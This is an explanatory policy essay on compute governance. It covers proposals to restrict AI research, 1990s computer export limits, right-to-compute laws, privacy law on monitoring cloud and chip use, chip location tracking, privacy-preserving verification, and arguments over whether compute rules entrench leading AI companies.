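Pressure to extend the rules to ordinary computers would come sooner if a government wanted to prevent misuse as well as dangerous training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some capable models already run on consumer hardware. Chip-level controls against every malicious use would therefore have to cover that hardware from the start.

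### Why strict proposals restrict research

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues also want to stop the algorithms from improving. Their agreement would restrict the research on training methods that Barnett would limit, along with work on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. Officials could also restrict research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

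Each country would penalise researchers who broke the rules. Besides the interviews Barnett mentions, the United States and China could place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies have around a million employees. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence, at humanity's expense, as a crime against humanity.

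Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but defend them here because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, and limiting one doesn't stop progress in the other. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make dangerous AI possible on consumer computers. A sudden advance could do so with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. A completely different kind of AI might need few chips from the start.

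Compute limits alone would probably not slow research enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and suggests combining caps with legal measures.

The research limits would therefore protect owners of home computers at the expense of AI researchers. The limits could also expand, because officials could redefine restricted research as conditions changed, and the draft would let them include brain-inspired AI and other alternatives to current methods. Scher and colleagues admit that such work might involve only a few people with commonly available hardware. To enforce a ban on it, governments would have to monitor people who own only an ordinary computer.

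Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. This argument depends on their view that superintelligence may come soon and that the agreement could prevent it. Someone who doubts either would be giving up freedom for a gain in safety that might not come.

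The legal basis for a research ban is also uncertain in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which might have led to a ruling, but it dropped the case.

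### The export limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States already required companies to get a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, calculated from a machine's design. Presidents revised the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

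From 1996 the rules divided countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan, while sales to Iran and Iraq were practically forbidden. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third tier, with these limits:

| Date | Third-tier limit in MTOPS | What reviewers reported about available machines |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military buyers | Stanford researchers thought machines below 4,000 to 5,000 were already uncontrollable |
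| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000, up from 85,000 | One of ten companies named by the government made such a machine |

Ordinary computers caught up with the limits partly because individual machines got faster. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the limit in force when it went on sale. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Apple advertised it as a "Personal Supercomputer" and surrounded it with tanks in a television commercial. The Clinton administration then raised the limit in January 2000.

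Buyers could also link slower machines that needed no licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective because they could not prevent this. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure because it ignored clusters and new processor designs. Officials at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that a cluster was harder to operate than to build.

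Officials also relied on weak evidence when they raised the limits on computer exports. They based the 1996 change on a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study predicted that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in it for this prediction. GAO's own enquiries suggested that third-tier countries could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sellers without restrictions. After the change, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

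GAO made similar criticisms of later increases. In March 2001 one of its officials told a Senate committee that the Clinton administration had not properly considered how the increases would affect national security, according to The Register (2001). The Bush administration then justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that machines that powerful would soon be widely available, but by May 2002 only Unisys was producing one.

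The State Department replied that clustering had made control impossible anyway, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. GAO asked the agencies to examine better options, and it reported that they studied a few replacements for MTOPS and planned no further action.

This history counts against the idea that limits on computing inevitably tighten. When the export controls reached a desktop computer, officials raised the limit. They were balancing a military lead against export earnings, and the United States could keep a lead while selling better machines each year. A government could not raise a limit meant to prevent a fixed danger without abandoning its goal. The old rules also restricted only exports, so Americans never had reason to fear for their own computers.

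Other lessons from export controls are less reassuring. James Lewis argues in *H200* that the MTOPS limits failed because buyers could combine weaker chips and officials had to update the rules constantly. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) studied CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. They found that such systems expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Controls can expand to more kinds of goods even as the limit on each kind rises.

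### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have responded to the prospect of wider controls by passing "right to compute" laws, which treat access to computing as an extension of existing rights. Montana passed the first in April 2025, with unanimous support in the state senate. It requires new AI regulations to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market group in Michigan that campaigns for such laws. American courts apply a similar test to many restrictions on fundamental rights. The law also requires companies to review their risks every year and to provide a way to return control of a system to people.

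In March 2026 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, promoted its own Right to Compute Act. The bill would require state agencies to demonstrate a compelling interest before imposing new rules on AI tools or other emerging computing technologies. It also covers cloud computing and data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

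In early 2026, the Mackinac Center reported that legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering similar bills. Ohio's bill had received four committee hearings and New Hampshire's HB 1124 had received one, while South Carolina's had gone to committee. A separate group in New Hampshire wanted to add the right to the state constitution.

A law like Montana's would make it hard for a state to require registration of home computers or licenses for small clusters. It would be less of an obstacle to requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, since the rule would affect few companies and the state could cite catastrophic risks. The law sets a test that regulations have to pass, and courts would decide how strict that test is.

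State right-to-compute laws cannot stop federal export controls or a treaty that Congress puts into effect, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. They also do not require Nvidia to sell chips or a cloud provider to accept a customer. A later legislature could repeal a statute, although a constitutional amendment would be harder to undo. The measures Scher and colleagues propose would be international and national, so a state right to compute would offer little protection against them.

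Meanwhile, states are restricting data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 28 data-centre laws by 1 July 2026, many about electricity prices, water or oversight. Dozens of cities had paused construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it, and a New York moratorium was awaiting the governor's decision. The Mackinac Center treats zoning and resource use as separate from the right to compute, but ALEC's broader wording could subject some of these measures to its test.

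### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against overreach. Governments should:

1. exclude small-scale AI computing and chips not meant for AI;
2. use methods and technologies that protect privacy;
3. reserve compute controls for harms that they have to prevent in advance;
4. review controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year;
5. give every control legal safeguards, in statute if possible.

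Excluding small-scale computing is the only measure that would by itself keep home computers out of the rules. This exclusion was easy to apply in 2022, when data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer and AI hardware may become harder to separate. In principle, someone could train a model on many linked gaming cards.

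They also accept that risky capabilities will become achievable on computers the rules don't cover, and rely on defences developed beforehand. A government that follows this advice eventually stops trying to prevent everyone from reaching a given capability. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be ready in time, so they would restrict research instead.

Privacy protections would make wider monitoring less harmful, but they might make it easier for people to accept. Reserving compute controls for very large harms would keep them from being used against ordinary crime. That limit would not stop the controls from expanding in response to a feared catastrophe, which is the kind of harm that Sastry and colleagues think justifies them.

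An annual review could loosen or tighten the rules. The export limits show that requiring a review does not guarantee a careful one. From 1998, the law required the president to justify each new limit to Congress by assessing foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found that the justification for the 2002 increase addressed only foreign availability, and did so inadequately.

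Legal safeguards would do more to slow the spread of these rules. Sastry and colleagues suggest limits on what regulators may control, whom they may regulate and what information they may demand, backed by public consultation and judicial review. Officials would then have to defend each extension of the rules in public, and people affected could challenge it in court.

The safeguards would be strongest if the law itself excluded small-scale computing, with a minimum cluster size that regulators could not lower on their own. Scher and colleagues instead let the treaty's technical body change its 16-chip limit as needed. A minimum set in law would prevent officials from extending the rules to home computers without a public vote, but the legislature could still change it if it decided that a home computer could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

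## What would monitoring compute reveal about its users?

A law that exempts home computers can still expose people and companies that use larger machines. How much it exposes depends on what officials collect. A list of chips and their owners reveals almost nothing about anyone's work, but collecting a developer's code and training data would reveal nearly all of the developer's work.

### From chip registers to source code

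The table starts with the least intrusive kind of monitoring:

| Information collected | Who would hold it | What someone could infer | Policy goal that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Chipmakers and a national or international registry | A firm's investment plans; a state's total computing power | Counting the installed base and noticing missing chips |
| Location of each chip | Chipmaker, data-centre operator or export-control agency | Which country or site holds a cluster, including a military one | Stopping chips from reaching banned countries |
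| Customer identity | Cloud provider, and a government that demands it | Who is behind an account; where that person logs in | Refusing banned customers and tracing attackers |
| Billing and usage totals | Cloud provider, and a regulator above some threshold | When a firm trains a model and roughly how large it is | Enforcing compute thresholds |
| Type of workload | Cloud provider or a monitoring device | Whether a firm is training or serving customers; how busy its product is | Finding unreported training runs |
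| Code, data or weights | Inspectors or auditors | Trade secrets, military uses, personal details in the data | Checking what a model was trained to do |

This order fits companies better than individuals. A large developer will usually give its name but not its usage figures, whereas a dissident who rents one server for a website may care only about keeping their name private. Governments worry most about revealing secret sites, although they have disclosed more sensitive information before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to reveal where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

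Cloud providers already record much of what monitoring would reveal, for billing and fraud detection, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Governments have started to ask for some of it. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

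Usage totals look harmless but can give away a model's size. If a developer rents the cluster of 20,000 H100s from the earlier example for 90 days, the bill implies about 6 × 10^25 operations. A competitor who saw it might assume that the developer, like Meta with its largest Llama 3 model, used 38.5 tokens of training data for each parameter. The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives:

N ≈ √(6 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 38.5)) ≈ 5 × 10^11

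A competitor would guess that the developer's model has 500 billion parameters, and would get a rough idea of its release date from when the compute rental ended. The size estimate would be wrong if the developer had used the rented time for many small experiments.

A full inspection, at the other end of the table, may be more than anyone can carry out. The same review describes four levels of assurance for AI audits, defined by Brundage and colleagues. The highest includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware, and they think it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

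### Limits in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials normally need a warrant to read someone's private files. The Supreme Court has given much less protection to information that people hand to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer could not use the amendment to keep the bank's records of his account from investigators. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to dialled telephone numbers. Under this "third-party doctrine", a company that rents chips from a provider could hardly object on constitutional grounds if the provider disclosed the bill.

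*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court ruled that they needed a warrant because such records trace nearly all of a person's movements and nobody really chooses to share them. It called the decision narrow and did not change the rule for ordinary business records. Records of chip-hours are much more like bank records than location records. A log of every internet address from which someone signed in is a harder case, although federal appeals courts declined several times between 2018 and 2021 to extend *Carpenter* to such addresses.

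Cloud providers also have rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A law giving officials instant access to a provider's customer list would have the same defect.

The U.S. Constitution gives foreign buyers of chips little protection. *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of property in Mexico belonging to a Mexican citizen with no substantial ties to the United States. Location checks on exported chips are therefore easier to defend in an American court than checks on chips inside the country.

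For rented compute, the more important limit is the Stored Communications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that Congress passed the act in 1986 to govern access to emails and other messages that service providers store. The act also covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which describes most cloud providers. These companies may not give customer records to the government without legal process, the customer's consent or an emergency. A subpoena is enough for a name and payment details, but access logs may require a court order.

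The Act has been criticized on privacy grounds. McCutcheon (2024) argues in *Impractical and Unconstitutional* that the Act is both impractical and unconstitutional after *Carpenter*. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, objects to a provision that lets investigators order a provider to preserve an account before they have a warrant, which in one case took them nine months to get. A preserved copy could include a developer's code as well as emails.

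The Act does not protect a company from having to disclose information about itself. California can require a developer to publish a transparency report because the report describes the developer's own model and does not disclose a customer's records.

### European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, such as a customer's name and internet address, but not a company's total chip-hours. Anyone who collects personal data may gather only what a stated purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. In 2014 the EU's highest court annulled a directive that made phone and internet companies store records on practically all their users. A law requiring cloud providers to store every customer's logins would be open to the same challenge.

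The GDPR also allows a company to process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. An American rule does not qualify, so a European reseller of American cloud services could be unable to comply with both the rule and the GDPR.

European law lets regulators examine AI companies more closely. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and energy use, and the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

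### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department tried to introduce identity checks in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity. They would also have had to report, within 15 days of learning of it, any foreign customer training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks.

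The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), which campaigns for digital privacy, supported the aim but not the method. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. A driving licence does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, so Americans might have had to send their passports, and providers would probably have kept copies to show auditors. The group wanted providers to destroy these documents promptly after checking them.

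Foreign customers stood to lose more privacy. Providers would have kept their payment details, phone numbers and the IP address and time of each login for two years after the account closed, whether or not anyone suspected them of wrongdoing. That conflicts with the European principle of collecting as little data as possible, and the stored data would attract hackers. The Global Network Initiative coalition warned of harm to civil-society groups and marginalised people around the world in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024).

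The reporting duty also had a legal flaw. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out that it would make cloud providers hand over records that the Stored Communications Act bars them from disclosing, a conflict the proposal did not mention. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies. They argued that a president's general emergency powers, which the department relied on, do not override a later and more specific statute.

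CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, and ten other associations doubted in a joint letter that the checks would work. They wrote that criminals would give false names, and that a presidential advisory committee had concluded that verification was unlikely to reduce abuse. They also said that providers do not know how customers train their models. In a separate filing, CCIA (2024) suggested that the department might be exceeding the authority Congress had given it.

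These companies would have had to pay for the checks, so they had a reason to dismiss them. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) notes that most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized firms. The argument about false names is also much weaker for frontier training than for a rented web server. A run of 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $138 million at $2 an hour. A front company could still rent that much, but it would have to negotiate contracts and make large bank payments. Checks that applied only to customers of this size would have served the AI part of the proposal and exempted small users, as Egan and Heim's earlier plan did.

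The department apparently never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and a website that tracks the Federal Register showed no final version early in 2026. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports, but the identity checks rested on an order from his own first term. Some checks have returned through export controls. Under a November 2026 rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres vet their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

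### Location checks and the H20

In May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build location verification into exported AI chips (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). A location check need not be precise. With the reply-time method described earlier, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. That is all an export-control officer needs to know, though the reply time doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia.

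Foreign buyers worry about what else a trackable chip might do. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into its H20 chip. The H20 has reduced performance for the Chinese market, and Nvidia had announced about two weeks earlier that Washington would let it resume sales. The regulator cited American calls for tracking chips and claims by AI experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down. It published no technical evidence of backdoors.

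Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In a post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that was designed to give the government access and turned out to have security flaws.

The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. This answers Reber's objection to a legal mandate but is less likely to satisfy Beijing, because a chip that accepts updates from its maker could gain new functions later, and a Chinese buyer cannot check the maker's intentions. Press reports soon described Chinese officials discouraging purchases of the H20. The officials also wanted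 companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been their main reason.

The American dispute then moved to whether tracking was possible. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

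Nvidia's own software supports Foster. In late 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Within a year, and before Congress had passed any law requiring it, Nvidia made the software compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The requirement was introduced on 30 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 processors. That is about half a per cent of the 20 million AI chips thought to be in data centres that August.

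In December congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed when *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) was written. The Act's effect on privacy will depend on which method the Commerce Department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blogger's reading of the March text, points out that periodic on-site audits would satisfy it as well as pings would. An auditor walking through a data centre would learn far more than a ping reveals, since a ping only times a reply. Rehman objects instead that audits announced in advance give smugglers time to move things.

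### Proving a claim without showing the work

Engineers hope to avoid much of this exposure with privacy-preserving verification, in which an inspector learns only whether a particular statement is true. A developer might prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations.

One method, Shavit's scheme of saved snapshots, relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The steps would be roughly as follows:

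1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights and gives the inspector only their hashes.
2. Afterwards the inspector picks some stretches of the run at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats those stretches from the saved weights and data.
4. The inspector learns only whether the results match the hashes.

Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified a fifth of them. Checking ten at random gives an 89 per cent chance of hitting at least one false segment (1 − 0.8^10), but requires repeating 1 per cent of the training. For a run of 10^26 operations, that would take about 950 H100s running for a month. The work would be done on a neutral cluster, which would briefly hold the developer's secrets. Repeated calculations on AI chips can differ slightly, so inspectors would have to allow some error without leaving room for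 cheating. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need for a neutral cluster, but Shavit judged them too inefficient at this scale.

The other method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot see into. Nvidia's H100 has one. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to sign a report on the software it is running. An inspector could approve a program that counts operations, then accept its signed total without seeing the data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such protection did not yet extend across the many chips of a frontier training run. Researchers have also broken into similar sealed areas on Intel processors several times. Any government relying on the signed reports would also have to trust Nvidia's keys, even if it distrusted the company.

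As of April 2026, the review rated both methods as needing research and development, though companies were already selling some of the components for ordinary cloud security. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case beside each AI chip. They expect that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

Even a perfect proof covers only the chips that take part in it, so inspectors would still need a complete register of chips to rule out a forbidden run elsewhere.

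## Does compute governance protect the companies already ahead?

Critics suspect that compute governance protects the companies already ahead. Audits, registers and identity checks cost money, and a large developer can spread that cost over far more revenue than a new one can. Regulators could also favour applicants they know, caps could lock in the current ranking of companies, and large firms could shape the rules to suit themselves.

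### Compliance costs

A safety framework or an outside audit has a minimum cost, however small the company. Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb such fixed costs and a startup cannot. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with what a product does.

The usual reply is that high thresholds spare small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that training a model above such a threshold costs millions of dollars, so the rules do not burden small companies, universities or individual researchers. How well this works depends on the threshold. As calculated earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $138 million at $2 per chip-hour. Suppose that a developer also employs ten compliance specialists at $200,000 each, or $2 million a year:

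| Training run (operations) | Cost of renting the chips | $2 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $138 million | 1.4% |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 14% |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 140% |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 1,400% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because the rental cost leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. Even so, compliance is a minor expense at 10^26 operations and a noticeable one at 10^25, and at 10^24 it costs more than the training run.

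The $2 million is an assumption, and strict oversight could cost far more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, more than it costs to rent the compute for a run of 10^26 operations. Anthropic chose to do this, and a smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators. But a law requiring something similar of every developer above 10^26 operations would keep many companies out.

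The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate concerns state AI laws in general and depends on CCIA's own assumptions, so it cannot show what a compute threshold costs one developer.

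Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, requires third-party audits as well as disclosures like those California and New York demand. Its revenue threshold is $500 million. For a company just above that, $2 million is 0.4 per cent of revenue, but a contract like Anthropic's with Accenture would be 40 per cent. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the bill as fairly light, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their support suggests that they can afford it, but it is weaker evidence about the bill's effect on competition, since a company might also welcome a cost that hurt its rivals more.

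A revenue test protects startups well, but the smallest companies it covers are challengers that have just become successful. Such a company may pay nearly as much for an audit as a rival with a hundred times its revenue. Whether this slows it down depends mostly on the audit's price.

### What happens if thresholds fall

A legislature might lower its threshold because better algorithms had made dangerous models cheaper to train. Even if it leaves the threshold unchanged, reaching it will cost less as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing performance each year, a training run of 10^26 operations will cost about $18 million after five years, and a run of 10^25 operations will cost about $1.8 million.

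David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar objection in October 2026 to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. He wrote that its threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, has a threshold ten times higher.

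Sacks is right about what would happen with a compute threshold alone. But the framework behind the draft, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also has a size test that limits it to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup that trained a model for $1.8 million would be exempt until it grew past one of those figures. Sacks's objection is therefore much weaker if Congress keeps the size test in the final law.

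The size test also exempts small companies whose models are dangerous. As training gets cheaper, more small companies will be able to build such models. Legislators then have to choose between burdening small developers and leaving some risky models outside the rules.

Regular updates to the threshold would make this choice matter less. In its comments on a draft Californian policy report, the Institute for Law & AI expects that some models above a threshold will turn out not to need special attention, while some below it will. It warns that bills tend to lose their provisions for updating unless someone champions them. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists other ways to select models, including benchmark scores and numbers of users. These track capability or reach more closely than compute does, but developers learn them only after training.

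### Licences and known applicants

Regulators have reasons to be cautious about newcomers. If an agency approves a model that causes a disaster, the public will blame the agency, but few people will notice if it keeps a competitor from getting started. An established developer can also show a safety record and already knows the officials.

Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major American airline). The case shows how strongly a licensing agency can protect incumbents. But the board controlled routes and fares, so limiting competition was part of its job. Dario Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests whether aircraft are safe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that the government should be able to block models that fail safety tests, with protections against political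 favouritism.

Whether compute governance protects the companies already ahead depends largely on whether developers must get permission or the government must act to stop them. Under a licence, a developer has to wait for an official's approval, and the delay alone can ruin a company with little money. Anthropic's draft bill would let a newcomer train and release a model without permission. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

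Some proposals for controlling hardware would favour known applicants more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues would exempt chip buyers with a good record from licensing, so a new company, having no record, would still need a licence. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs as small as 10^22 operations, or about $14,000 in chip rental.

### Caps on training

A cap on training compute favours any developer that has already passed it. Suppose a government banned new runs above 10^26 operations but let people keep using existing models. xAI would keep Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and no competitor could legally train with as much. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed threefold each year, a competitor could match Grok 4 within the cap after about a year and a half:

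ln(5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.5 years

The strictest plans also restrict research on algorithms and would make that advantage last much longer. A quota on chip production would favour incumbents too, because they already own most of the chips.

A speed limit that binds only the leading companies reduces their advantage, at least for a while. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the wait delayed the leaders by its full length and did not affect the followers, one waiting period would remove half to three-quarters of that lead. But a follower that reached the frontier would then face the same limit, so the rule would make it easier for challengers to catch up but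 leave them struggling to pull ahead.

### Influence over the rules

Regulatory capture is the process by which special interests bend state intervention in their favour. It can happen without corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that an industry has more money and a stronger interest in a given rule than the scattered public does. Citing Thomas Metcalf, it adds that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

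Vague laws make it easier for leading companies to shape the rules they operate under. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) predicts that when rules are unclear, regulators will defer to standards that industry offers. This could happen with compute rules, because there is still no agreed method for counting the operations used to train a model, and the largest developers know the most about how to do it.

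Captured rules can be too weak as well as too strict. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) describe a Washington state law on facial recognition that passed with Microsoft's support. It provided for optional audits, though many campaigners had wanted to ban police use. They fear a federal AI law that requires basic disclosures and stops states from requiring more. Such a law would shield large developers from public accountability, regardless of its effect on their competitors.

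*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, however, finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing rules. Research on regulatory capture gives good reason to watch for it in AI, but does not establish that a compute threshold has kept any competitor out.

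### The charge against Anthropic

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit everyone. A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic's warnings about an AI-powered cyberattack were meant to push legislators into limiting open-source models, according to Fortune (2025).

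The dispute grew in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the leading companies to slow down together. Such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, and Amodei wanted the government to mediate or enable the talks. Sacks called this an attempt to form a cartel. He also denied that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. After Amodei published a second essay in November, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that requirements only frontier companies can afford would let them write the rules and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase.

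Amodei had already answered the general charge in an August reply to the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed to the exemptions in California's bills, lighter tests for models behind the frontier, and a version of pacing that would not restrain companies that are catching up. In his view, AI concentrates power because of scaling laws, with or without regulation. He argued that publishing weights helps only somewhat, because the advantage then shifts to whoever has the most chips.

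The exemptions are real, but Amodei overstated one when he wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. The law's lighter duties also apply to companies below that revenue if they exceed its compute threshold. His point about pacing is sound for companies behind the frontier, though it depends on Congress adopting Anthropic's preferred version.

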